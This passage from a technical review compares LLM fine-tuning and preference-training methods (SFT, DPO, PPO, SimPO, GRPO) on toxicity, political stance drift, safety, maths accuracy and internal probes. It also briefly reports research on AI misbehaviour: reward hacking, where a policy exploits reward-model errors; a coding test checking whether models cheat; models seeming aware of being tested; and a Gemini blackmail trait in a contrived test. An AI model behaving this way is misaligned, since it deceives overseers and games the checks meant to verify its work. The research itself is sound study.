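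Another possible cause is the missing SFT stage. Thakkar and colleagues put the prompts into Mistral's instruction format, which marks where the user's request ends and the answer should begin. SFT directly teaches a pretrained model what to write after those markers, but DPO doesn't, so most of the probability can go to text that is in neither the preferred nor the rejected response.

After DPO with QLoRA on harmlessness data, pretrained Mistral scored 0.590 on MMLU, the same as before, and 0.402 on BIG-Bench Hard, slightly higher than before. The damage was therefore mostly in how the model continued severe prompts and answered open-ended requests, so testing on MMLU alone would have missed it.

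SFT and DPO also used different adapters. The SFT adapters had rank 64 but covered only two attention matrices per layer, while the DPO adapters had rank 16 and covered all seven attention and MLP matrices. On Mistral 7B, SFT therefore trained about 27 million weights and DPO about 42 million. The researchers used validation data to choose each rank and α from nine combinations. They used the same settings for pretrained and instruction-tuned models, so the settings alone don't explain why the ranking changed, though they could explain part of the gap between SFT and DPO on any one model.

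SFT took about 15 minutes per run on BeaverTails and 20 on HH-RLHF, while DPO took 60 and 90. DPO thus took 4 to 4.5 times as long, more than the factor of three expected from counting passes through the model. The larger number of adapted matrices may explain some of the excess. Running both methods with five seeds on BeaverTails would take a little over six hours on one card, so a small team could repeat the central comparison in a day.

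### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data

Thakkar and colleagues also trained on both kinds of BeaverTails data together. On Mistral Instruct with QLoRA, the toxicity scores were:

| Training data | SFT | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness | 1.981 | 3.520 |
| Helpfulness | 1.145 | 2.170 |
| Both | 0.991 | −0.025 |

DPO did better than SFT on each kind of data alone, but worse on the mixture, where it left the model more toxic than before training. On pretrained Mistral, DPO scored −9.419 with the mixture, about the same as with helpfulness data alone.

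The researchers suggest that the model receives conflicting responses to similar prompts. The conflict could be more direct, because the way they built the data allows the same pair to appear twice with opposite labels if the unsafe response is also the more helpful one. DPO then pushes the margin between the two responses in opposite directions, while SFT makes both responses more likely.

Unequal amounts of data might also matter. The harmlessness set has 46,625 pairs and the helpfulness set has 297,394, so if the researchers simply pooled them, fewer than one pair in seven would be about harmlessness. But the imbalance can't explain the result for Mistral Instruct, which scores much lower with the mixture than with either dataset alone.

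Merging separately trained models worked better than training one model on the mixed data. Merging the helpful and harmless DPO versions of Mistral Instruct gave a toxicity score of 3.717 and an AlpacaEval win rate of 15.7%, each slightly better than the best separate model's result. The merge used DARE, which drops a random share of each model's weight changes and scales up the rest. Merging did not repair models that had already failed. The merged DPO versions of pretrained Mistral had a toxicity score of −8.602.

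### Later tests with other starting models

All four models in Thakkar and colleagues' study date from 2023. Later studies have repeated parts of the design with other models and mostly agree that DPO needs a model that can already answer in the right form.

*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) trained the pretrained model OPT-350M on HH-RLHF. A reward model classed 22% of responses as helpful before training, 56% after SFT, 46% after DPO, and 66% after SFT followed by DPO. The harmlessness rates, in the same order, were 42%, 48%, 36% and 44%. SFT ranks ahead of DPO, as with the pretrained models above, but SFT ran for two epochs while DPO ran for one and used LoRA. Each rate also comes from only 50 prompts, so the 12-point gap in harmlessness between SFT and DPO is six responses.

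*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* includes a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. DPO needed to start from an SFT model to work well, and offline DPO without an SFT stage often did no better than SFT alone. ORPO seemed to depend less on a prior SFT stage, which fits its built-in SFT term, but it still benefited from one in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests.

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) tested a GPT-2-sized model on recognising paraphrases and continuing sonnets, and found that DPO gave only marginal gains over strong SFT.

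The right amount of SFT depends on the method that follows it. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, trained models to find security flaws in code. More epochs of SFT consistently helped DPO and ORPO, but too many limited GRPO's gains, because a model that has overfitted to the SFT data explores fewer possible answers. When a comparison starts DPO and GRPO from the same SFT model, the number of SFT epochs can therefore favour one of them.

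The starting model can determine whether DPO moves generated text toward or away from human writing. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) applied DPO to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two datasets of human-written responses, starting from either the unchanged model or a version already trained on the human responses with SFT. DPO always widened the preference margin, but it also made the human responses less probable. It moved the generated text closer to human writing in three of the four combinations of model and dataset when it started from the unchanged model, but further away in all four when it started from the SFT version.

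SFT depends less than DPO on what the starting model has already learned. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) experimented with newer pretrained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They first used SFT to give copies of Llama 3.1 8B different political leanings. A second round of SFT, on balanced data, brought every copy close to neutral, whereas DPO on balanced data left the copies close to the leanings they had after the first round. A team that wants to preserve most of a model's existing behaviour may therefore prefer DPO, while one that wants to replace it may do better with SFT.

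### Five offline methods at four sizes

Xiaoyi Li's 2026 study addresses model size more directly. Li built oxRL, an open-source training framework with 51 algorithms, and completed about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The study used 235 H100 GPU-hours, which cost about $705.

The models trained on 7,473 school maths problems from GSM8K. For the preference methods, each model generated its own responses, which became the preference pairs. SFT used the dataset's solutions. The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K's test problems, counting only answers in the required format:

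| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B (LoRA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT was the best offline method and SimPO the worst, 15.7 points behind. At 7 billion, the two swapped places, and SFT barely improved on the starting model. Li attributes the reversal to model size, but several other things changed along with it. Li also sensibly advises teams to test methods at the size they plan to deploy.

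### How answer format affects the reversal

The low scores at 3 billion parameters are mostly due to answer format. The table uses strict matching, which requires the answer to follow a set marker. Flexible extraction accepts an answer anywhere in the response, usually by taking the last number. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% with strict matching and 62.9% with flexible extraction, so it solved many problems but didn't write the answers in the required format.

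Training lowered the 3B model's accuracy on the flexible measure, to 44.3% after SFT, 42.9% after DPO and 40.6% after SimPO. With strict matching, SFT and DPO appear to improve accuracy.

Format also affects the ranking at 7 billion parameters. These are the two scores for each method, from the original runs:

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 1.5B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
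| SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

With flexible extraction, SimPO moves only from fifth place to fourth. Li interprets its high strict score as a sign that SimPO teaches format well. The score could also mean that the model marks the right answer and then keeps writing, so flexible extraction picks up a later number.

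The ranking of SFT and DPO reverses with model size under both measures. With flexible extraction, SFT leads by 5.8 points at 1.5 billion parameters, and DPO leads by 4.7 points at 7 billion.

The training data may explain this, with size playing only an indirect role. SFT used the same solutions at every size, while the preference pairs came from the model itself. For a weak model, the dataset's solutions are better than most of what it writes. A 7-billion-parameter model that already solves three quarters of the problems may have little to learn from imitating them, and its preference pairs contain better responses than a weaker model's. Running SFT on each model's own correct responses could test this explanation, because both methods would then train on text of similar quality.

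### One learning rate and one untested condition

All the methods used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ at every size, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. LoRA usually needs a rate about ten times as high, so the 7B models, which all used it, may have been undertrained. The listed settings also imply only about 150 updates per run. The low learning rate could explain why SFT gained only 0.6 points at 7B, although DPO and SimPO did improve at the same setting.

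SimPO's other settings are unusual too. Li lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so the loss reaches its midpoint only when the chosen response leads by 5 in average log-probability per token, compared with 0.5 at the more usual β = 2 and γ = 1. A lead of 5 makes the chosen response's typical token about 150 times as probable as the rejected one's, so the loss keeps widening the gap long after the model ranks the pair correctly. That could explain SimPO's poor results on the small models, where full fine-tuning allowed large changes.

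Li tested whether LoRA caused the reversal by training the 3B model both ways:

| Method | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 18.35 | 18.04 |
| DPO | 14.44 | 16.00 |
| SimPO | 6.90 | 6.90 |

The scores are close, and Li concludes that model size, not LoRA, explains the reversal. But what Li calls a 2×2 factorial design lacks one of its four conditions, full fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters, because the hardware couldn't handle it. LoRA could therefore still matter at 7 billion parameters even if it makes no difference at 3 billion.

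Two of the LoRA scores, 18.04 for SFT and 6.90 for SimPO, are also suspicious because they exactly match the full fine-tuning scores from before Li repeated the 3B runs with new seeds. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so in both cases the two models got the same number right. This could be a coincidence, but adapters at the same learning rate should normally have learned more slowly than full fine-tuning. The code is public, so someone could check whether those runs really used adapters.

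The run times also differ by more than model size can explain. SFT and DPO took about 12 minutes on the 3B model, with or without LoRA, and around 330 to 360 minutes on the 7B model, which is about 27 times as long for a little over twice as many parameters. If the 7B runs made more updates or used a slower memory setup, size is not the only difference between the last two columns of the main results.

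### Seeds that changed nothing

After the first runs, Li found a bug in the framework that made it always order the training examples with seed 0, whatever seed the user gave. Repeated runs of an offline method therefore used the same examples in the same order and produced identical models. DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored 51.18% with all three seeds.

Li fixed the fault and retrained all five offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters, with three seeds each. The ranking stayed the same, but DPO's average fell from 51.2% to 49.1% and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

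The repair did not cover the 7B runs. Each method had two runs at that size, but they were copies of each other, so the study has only one independent result per method at the size where the ranking reversed. With strict matching, SimPO leads DPO by 2 points, a gap that a change of seed could produce. DPO leads SFT by 7.4 points, which is harder to attribute to luck. Li deserves credit for reporting the fault. Other teams could easily have the same fault without noticing, since a spread of exactly zero makes a method look very stable.

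### What five seeds can detect

Li's other main claim is that changing DPO's loss hardly helps. Li compared standard DPO with 19 variants on the 1.5B model, using five seeds for each. Testing 19 variants at the usual significance threshold of 0.05 would probably produce a false positive, so Li divided the threshold by 19 to get 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse.

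This test can detect only large differences. Suppose that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, slightly less than the 2.27 that Li reports for DPO. The standard error of the difference between two averages of five runs is then

2 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 1.26 points

With ten runs in total, a t-test has 8 degrees of freedom, and a threshold of 0.0026 requires a difference of 4.30 standard errors. The two averages must therefore differ by at least 4.30 × 1.26 = 5.4 points. A variant whose true advantage is exactly that large would still miss the threshold almost half the time. The chance of detecting different true advantages is approximately:

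| True advantage over DPO | Chance of a significant result |
| --- | --- |
| 1 point | Under 1% |
| 2 points | 3% |
| 4 points | 25% |
| 6.8 points | 80% |

Li claims 80% power to detect a difference of 1 point, but reaching that power would take about 120 seeds per variant instead of five, or 2,400 runs for DPO and 19 variants. Li's 100 runs took about 30 GPU-hours, so the larger experiment would take about 720 GPU-hours and cost $2,160 at $3 per hour. A well-funded laboratory could afford that, but it is three times the cost of the whole study.

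The finding that no variant beats DPO is therefore much weaker than it sounds. ORPO averaged 53.9% and DPOP 53.6%, compared with 49.8% for DPO, and leads that large would matter in practice. Their p-values were 0.013 and 0.019, so either would have passed the usual threshold if Li had tested only that variant. These leads may be luck, since the best of 19 noisy results will usually look good, but the experiment can't rule out a real advantage of 4 points.

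ORPO and DPOP plausibly have a real advantage because both counteract likelihood displacement. ORPO includes an SFT term, and according to oxRL's documentation, DPOP prevents the chosen response from becoming less probable. SFT was also the best offline method at this size, so a loss that keeps the chosen responses likely might do well here. A new experiment with only DPO, ORPO and DPOP could test this with far fewer runs than a comparison of all 20.

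The data behind this calculation may also be unreliable. Li states that 12 of the 20 methods ended with identical losses for all five seeds, as expected from the seed fault. Yet every method has a spread in accuracy, from 0.6 to 5.1 points. Li evaluated the models by always picking the most likely token, so identical models should give identical answers. It is unclear what produced the spread for those 12 methods. If it doesn't measure variation between seeds, neither Li's significance tests nor the power calculation is reliable.

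Some variants may not match the published methods whose names they use. Li's paper lists ODPO as online DPO and EXO as a method based on exponentiated gradients, but oxRL's documentation calls them "Offset DPO" and "Efficient Exact Optimization". All the variants ran with default settings, which may have made some of them perform worse. A team can reasonably start with standard DPO because it is well understood, but these runs don't show that the alternatives are useless.

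### When on-policy training is worth its cost

Li also ran three forms of on-policy training at the two smallest sizes. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO scored 58.0%, 3.6 points more than SFT. It took 84 minutes on two GPUs, or 2.8 GPU-hours, compared with 0.23 for SFT and 0.33 for DPO. At $3 per GPU-hour, GRPO would cost about $8.40 and SFT about $0.70.

On the 0.5B model, GRPO used 6.1 GPU-hours, almost 90 times as many as SFT, and scored 1.5 points lower, probably because the smaller model rarely produced a correct answer to learn from. GRPO sampled four responses per problem, and the model gets no update from a problem when all four are wrong. If all problems were equally hard, this would happen 42% of the time for a model with 19.6% accuracy, compared with 22% for a model with 31.2% accuracy. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the actual rates are higher at both sizes.

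The form of the loss made a large difference in these runs. GSPO, which applies the probability ratio to the whole response rather than to each token, scored 19.9% at 0.5 billion parameters and 39.6% at 1.5 billion, about 13 and 18 points below GRPO. CISPO collapsed to 0.2% and 5.2%. These gaps are hard to reconcile with Li's conclusion that the choice of loss changes the score by about 1 point and online training by about 9. The offline results also include SimPO's deficit of 11.5 points.

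The study left out GRPO at 3 and 7 billion parameters because each run needed two GPUs. It therefore does not show whether on-policy training would have kept its lead at the size where SimPO and DPO overtook SFT.

### Differences outside the trained task

The choice of method mattered much less on tests unlike the training data. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of the five methods Li compared differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K. On MATH, which consists of competition problems, the same models scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. Their averages on three tests of general reasoning ranged from 59.0% to 59.5%, and the model before fine-tuning scored 59.3%. At 7 billion parameters, the best and worst methods differed by 9.4 points on GSM8K and 0.7 on the general tests.

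Li also reports that the ranking changed on MATH, where SimPO rose from last place to second. This order is probably noise, because with 5,000 test problems and accuracy around 27%, the standard error of a single score is about 0.6 points, more than the entire spread between the methods.

Short runs at a low learning rate may have changed little besides how the models answered school maths problems. This is reassuring for a team that wants to preserve other abilities, but it doesn't show that the methods are interchangeable for alignment, because the study used no human preferences and didn't measure helpfulness, harmlessness or expressed stance. Training on preferences about tone or safety is meant to affect responses to almost any prompt, and Thakkar and colleagues found large differences in toxicity between models whose MMLU scores were almost the same.

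Evidence from other model families suggests that size often changes the gap between methods without reversing their order. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares SFT and DPO on formal reasoning with models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. DPO was ahead at every size, mainly because it solved problems more consistently. At 4 billion, both methods solved 7,213 problems at least once, DPO alone solved another 25, and SFT alone solved another 8. At 27 billion, DPO raised the share of problems solved in all four attempts by 1.2 percentage points. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of new responses also varied with size but did not disappear at 70 billion parameters.

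## Differences in values, safety and internal representations

Two models can score the same on school maths but give answers that favour different positions on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues tested whether the alignment method alone can cause such a difference by training the same models on the same preference pairs with PPO, DPO and SimPO. When the pairs contained clearly opposed opinions, DPO usually changed a model's stance far more than PPO or SimPO did. But DPO's learning rate was 20 times as high as that of the other two methods, which could explain much of the gap.

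Drift is the change in a stance's average probability over a stage of training. If a model's answers support immigration with an average probability of 0.20 before training and 0.73 afterwards, the drift in support is +0.53. GPT-4o estimated the probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 25,000 of the answers again, and its labels matched GPT-4o's in 93% of cases.

### Stances learned during SFT

Bhatia and colleagues started with pretrained Llama 3 models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion. They trained all the weights rather than adapters, using four or eight H100s per run. They first applied SFT to each model using one of two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model.

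Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, and most of the change came in the first 9% of the run. Training on Alpaca left that probability almost unchanged and raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15. In the published samples, WildChat models often begin by saying that an AI has no personal opinions, while Alpaca models tend to pick a side. Developers usually choose these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, so they can easily give it political tendencies without meaning to.

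### Preference training on ordinary datasets

The researchers then trained the SFT models on 60,908 pairs from either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, for three epochs. These are the drifts on UltraFeedback for the small Llama model that had started with WildChat:

| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abortion | Support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
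| Immigration | Support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration | Oppose | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Climate change action | Support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate change action | Oppose | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.03 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these drifts as minimal and report similar results on HH-RLHF. Most are small, but a drift of 0.27 is hard to call minimal. On immigration and climate change, PPO and SimPO turned neutral answers into supportive ones, while DPO turned some into opposing ones. Each topic has only 50 questions, so drifts around 0.1 may be partly noise.

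The researchers attribute the small drifts to the data. The chosen and rejected responses in these datasets often differ in style or tone but express much the same opinion, so the labels contain little information about which opinion to prefer. This would also help explain why DPO on politically balanced data left models close to their earlier leanings in Liu, Xu and colleagues' experiments.

### Preference pairs with opposed opinions

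To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of opposing responses. For each of 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one response that supported a position and one that opposed it. They labeled the supportive response as chosen in half of the runs and the opposing response as chosen in the other half.

The table shows the drift in the preferred stance for two models that started with WildChat. Each figure is the unweighted average of the published results for the 11 topics.

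| Model | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 3B | Support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B | Oppose | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B | Support | −0.02 | +0.44 | +0.15 |
| Qwen3 4B | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.23 | 0.00 |

For example, training the Llama model to support immigration raised its support by 0.53 with DPO and 0.15 with SimPO, but didn't change it with PPO. When opposition was the preferred stance, SimPO made the models slightly more neutral and hardly ever more opposed.

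According to Bhatia and colleagues, DPO strongly amplifies a stance the SFT model already leans towards, but only partly shifts the model towards one it rarely expresses. The Qwen averages fit this description. The Llama averages do not, since DPO moved Llama slightly further towards opposition than towards support, raising its opposition on abortion by 0.90. The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. They say DPO's gradient is strongest when the preferred response is already likely, but the multiplier in that gradient starts at β/2 for every pair, however likely the responses are.

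Some topics are also poor tests of stance. For "family and relationship values", the opposing responses defend traditional family structures, and a judge could reasonably classify them as supporting family values. Training the Llama model on these responses with DPO raised its support by 0.18 and its opposition by 0.20. Averages over all 11 topics therefore probably understate how far DPO moved the models.

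### Why PPO and SimPO moved so little

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty. The penalty does have some effect, since a weaker one allowed larger drifts in a further experiment. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they set β to 0.05 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO, and in theory a smaller β ties a model less closely to its reference model.

The optimal policy scales each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), so a small β lets it move far from the reference model. Suppose that 2% of a model's answers oppose immigration and the reward model scores those answers 0.25 points higher than the rest. At β = 0.05, their odds increase by a factor of e^5, or about 148, and they make up 75% of the optimal policy's answers. If PPO had come close to its optimum, even a modest preference for one stance in the reward model should have changed the model a great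 deal.

PPO and SimPO may have stopped too early. Both used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻⁵ for DPO. Three epochs of 9,453 pairs in batches of 32 give about 890 updates. With Adam, the learning rate roughly limits how far each update can move a weight, so DPO could move each weight about 20 times as far. PPO and GRPO may need different learning rates from DPO because they train on different text. But SimPO and DPO both classify the same fixed pairs, so the comparison between those two is the hardest to interpret.

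The UltraFeedback runs support this explanation. Support for immigration came close to its peak after 21% of the run with PPO and 28% with SimPO, or about 38,000 and 51,000 training examples. The whole run on opposed opinions had only 28,000. PPO and SimPO also moved the Llama model further towards supporting immigration on UltraFeedback (+0.11 and +0.18) than on the pairs designed to make it more supportive (0.00 and +0.15).

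PPO had another disadvantage, since it can only reinforce answers that the policy generates. A WildChat model mostly gives neutral answers, and the dataset of opposed opinions has no neutral responses, so the reward model had no labels to tell it how to score them. Models that start with Alpaca take sides more often, which should give PPO more to work with. The published results fit this. For models that had started with Alpaca, PPO produced more drift than DPO on 8 of the 11 topics when opposition was the preferred stance. (The tables for two such models contain identical drifts, so one is probably a copy of the other, and this should count as a single result.)

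The effect of β on DPO is also unclear. Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller β keeps the model closer to its reference model, although in the DPO objective a smaller β lets the model move further from it. A run that stops before the optimum can drift less at a smaller β, but Adam makes this effect small. Because theory and this experiment disagree, anyone adjusting β to limit changes in stance would need to measure the result.

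The experiment shows that a model's stance can change greatly when the data clearly favour one opinion, but not that PPO is inherently better than DPO at preserving stances. Establishing that would require tuning the learning rate separately for each method and training long enough for each to level off, preferably with adapters as well as full fine-tuning.

### Gemini after SFT alone

Evidence from much larger models also suggests that SFT sets many of a model's tendencies. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had been through only pretraining and SFT on Gemini's usual data. The production models had also been through reinforcement learning and other stages.

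The SFT-only and production models behaved very similarly across the tests. Some tests presented the model with a moral dilemma and recorded how often it made the wrong decision, or how often it seemed aware of being in a test. Others measured unsafe answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless requests that looked harmful. In a coding test, the model had to make a program run faster, and a judge model checked whether it cheated. The tests also used 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users.

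Google DeepMind warns against applying the result to other model families, or even to future versions of Gemini. The result shows only that Gemini's particular training mostly didn't change these behaviours. Reinforcement learning could still change them if a developer rewarded a model for different things.

The SFT data may also pass on the effects of earlier reinforcement learning. Some of Gemini's SFT examples are model-written responses, and if the models that wrote them had been through reinforcement learning, the new model could learn their traits by imitation. The follow-up post, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, calls three of the SFT-only model's traits "hereditary": negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. The post reports that removing examples that show an unwanted trait, the obvious remedy, often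 works surprisingly poorly.

For a small team, the choice of SFT model may therefore matter more than the choice between DPO and PPO. The team can measure that model's stances and refusals without any training, then use the results as a baseline for judging what preference training has changed.

### Simulated survey answers from 59 countries

A model can change its stance without becoming more representative of what people think. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) had models answer World Values Survey questions as people of a given country, age, gender, education or income would. It compared the models' answers with real ones for 2,420 groups in 59 countries.

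The accuracy score for each question measures how close the model's probabilities for the answer options are to the distribution of real respondents' answers. Inequality across countries is the standard deviation of the countries' scores divided by their mean. If two countries score 0.8 and 0.6, the inequality is 0.14. Raising the higher score to 0.9 improves the average but also increases the inequality to 0.20.

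Preference training did not systematically improve either accuracy or equality. Human-labelled preference data generally preserved accuracy better than AI-labelled data. This is a reason for caution about replacing human labels with cheap ones from a language model when opinions matter.

The result is compatible with the strong effect of DPO on opposed opinions. Jian and colleagues asked whether training brought a model closer to the answers of particular populations, and ordinary preference datasets contain little information about those populations. They also measured multiple-choice answers, while Bhatia and colleagues classified free text, where a model can avoid taking a position.

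### Safety, factuality and diversity

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska et al., 2025) compared PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on a wider range of behaviour. All four methods started from the same SFT version of LLaMA 7B and used a mixture of general instructions and safety data. Llama 3.1 70B judged most responses against reference answers, and ties counted as successes. On a sample of 1,920 responses, human annotators agreed with the judge 98.4% of the time on safety and 84.8% on proactivity, which measures whether a refusal also offers a safe alternative.

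The safety score combined how often the model answered harmful requests, how often it refused harmless ones, and a broader judgement of harmlessness. Because it counts both kinds of error, the score is harder to game by refusing everything than a toxicity score alone.

PPO and DPO did best on safety, DPO and KTO did best on factual accuracy, and PPO best balanced conciseness and proactivity. The methods were about equally accurate on prompts like those in training and differed mainly on unfamiliar ones. KTO was the most accurate at low temperature, where models sample their answers less randomly, and DPO was the most accurate at high temperature, so a team should compare methods at the temperature it plans to use.

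DPO's good safety result seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' experiments, in which a DPO model gave safe answers far less often than a PPO model did. The choice of training pairs may explain the difference. When Xu and colleagues kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, DPO's safety rate came close to PPO's, but the model became much less helpful. Janiak and colleagues selected their safety pairs in the same way, from a related dataset, but mixed them with about 9,700 general instruction examples, which could have preserved helpfulness. Thakkar and colleagues' harmlessness results suggest that the starting model also matters. DPO did badly there mainly on a pretrained model, whereas Janiak and colleagues started from an SFT model.

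ORPO was the least safe of the four methods, and its safety fell sharply on unfamiliar prompts. Janiak and colleagues suggest that it inherits the weaknesses of SFT. They also applied it to a model that had already undergone SFT. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that ORPO's usual loss brought no benefit in that setup. Using only its preference term might have given a better result.

The study builds on work by Kirk and colleagues (2023), *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, which compared SFT with PPO-based RLHF. RLHF performed better on unfamiliar prompts, but its answers were less diverse. The RLHF objective makes some loss of diversity likely, because its optimal policy shifts probability towards the highest-scoring responses. In the earlier example of three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the reference model gives the best one a probability of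 10%, while the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives it 99.99%. DPO has the same optimum under ideal conditions, so there is no theoretical reason to expect more diversity from it.

Janiak and colleagues measured diversity by sampling 16 responses to each prompt and combining three measures of how much they differed. Overall diversity was similar across the methods. But on the measure that compares the meaning of whole responses, alignment training generally made them more alike than SFT did. A model can word its answers differently and still give the same advice, so a team that needs varied ideas should measure diversity of meaning separately.

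### Wrong labels and over-optimisation

Real preference labels contain mistakes, and the loss functions imply that these affect each method differently. Suppose that everyone prefers response A to response B, but some of the labels on such pairs are wrong. In those cases, SFT trains on B at full strength. DPO and IPO settle where the correct and incorrect labels balance. If a share q of the labels is wrong, the best gap between the two log-ratios is

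DPO: (1/β) log((1 − q)/q)

IPO: (1 − 2q)/(2β)

At β = 0.1, this gives:

| Wrong labels | Best gap, DPO | Best gap, IPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No limit | 5 |
| 1% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 10% | 22 | 4 |
| 20% | 14 | 3 |

A few wrong labels put a limit on DPO's gap, so noise can even reduce drift. IPO's target changes little.

This calculation assumes that the policy can't distinguish correctly labelled pairs from mislabelled ones. In a real dataset, each pair has its own text and usually only one label, so a model that trains for many epochs can memorise the mistakes. DPO would then widen the gap in the wrong direction for those pairs without limit. A small adapter wouldn't prevent this. Training for fewer epochs and stopping when accuracy on held-out pairs levels off is a more direct safeguard.

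In RLHF, the reward model learns from the same wrong labels. The policy can then exploit the reward model's errors, as it did in Sun and colleagues' runs with a learned reward model. This kind of reward hacking is also called over-optimisation.

Another weakness of GRPO is that its advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards. Suppose four equally good responses score 1.02, 1.01, 1.00 and 0.99 only because the reward model is slightly inconsistent. GRPO trains on this noise as strongly as on scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Skipping groups whose rewards are almost equal would avoid this, but the team would have to choose a threshold.

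### MT-Bench scores after six methods

Models with similar behaviour may still differ internally. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* examines this for six methods on three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. All the runs used LoRA at rank 16 and versions of UltraFeedback. The MT-Bench scores, out of 10, were:

| Method | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
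| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |

Only ORPO changed any model's score by more than 0.3 points. Each score is an average over 80 answers. If scores for single answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the standard error of the average is about 0.28, so these results are too noisy to rank the other five methods.

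ORPO's collapse on Llama is far too large to be noise of this kind, and it affected every category of question, from maths to roleplay. But the collapse probably isn't inherent to ORPO's loss, since ORPO left SmolLM3 almost unchanged here and worked normally on Llama 3.1 8B in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments. An unsuitable learning rate or a fault in how the software formatted the conversations could cause such a collapse. Repeating the Llama run with a lower learning rate and a few seeds would be a first check that needs little compute.

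### What probes find inside the models

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether information is easy to read from a model's internal state. As a model processes text, each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token. The researchers took the vector at the last token of the chosen response and subtracted the vector at the last token of the rejected one. They then trained the probe to distinguish these differences from the same differences with their signs reversed. If the probe succeeds, a single direction in the layer separates preferred responses from rejected ones.

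The probes separated the responses best after KTO, followed by GRPO. PPO and SimPO left the separation about where it was before training, while DPO and ORPO reduced it on Llama and Qwen. DPO therefore made preferences harder to read from the model's internal state, even though its MT-Bench scores hardly changed. This isn't necessarily a defect, because a linear probe can detect information that the model doesn't use and miss information that the model stores in a more complex form.

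The methods also used different versions of the data, with standard preference pairs for DPO and SimPO, several pairs per prompt for PPO and GRPO, and single responses marked good or bad for KTO. The fairest comparisons are therefore between DPO and SimPO, and between PPO and GRPO. Probe results differed within both comparisons, so the data version can't explain all the differences, though learning rates and other settings still could.

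*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* also uses sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of features and reconstruct each of a model's internal vectors from only a few of them, here 64. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as an apology or a piece of code. In each original model, the researchers picked a highly active feature and checked how active it was after training. ORPO sharply reduced that feature's activity in Llama and Qwen, which fits the drop in their scores.

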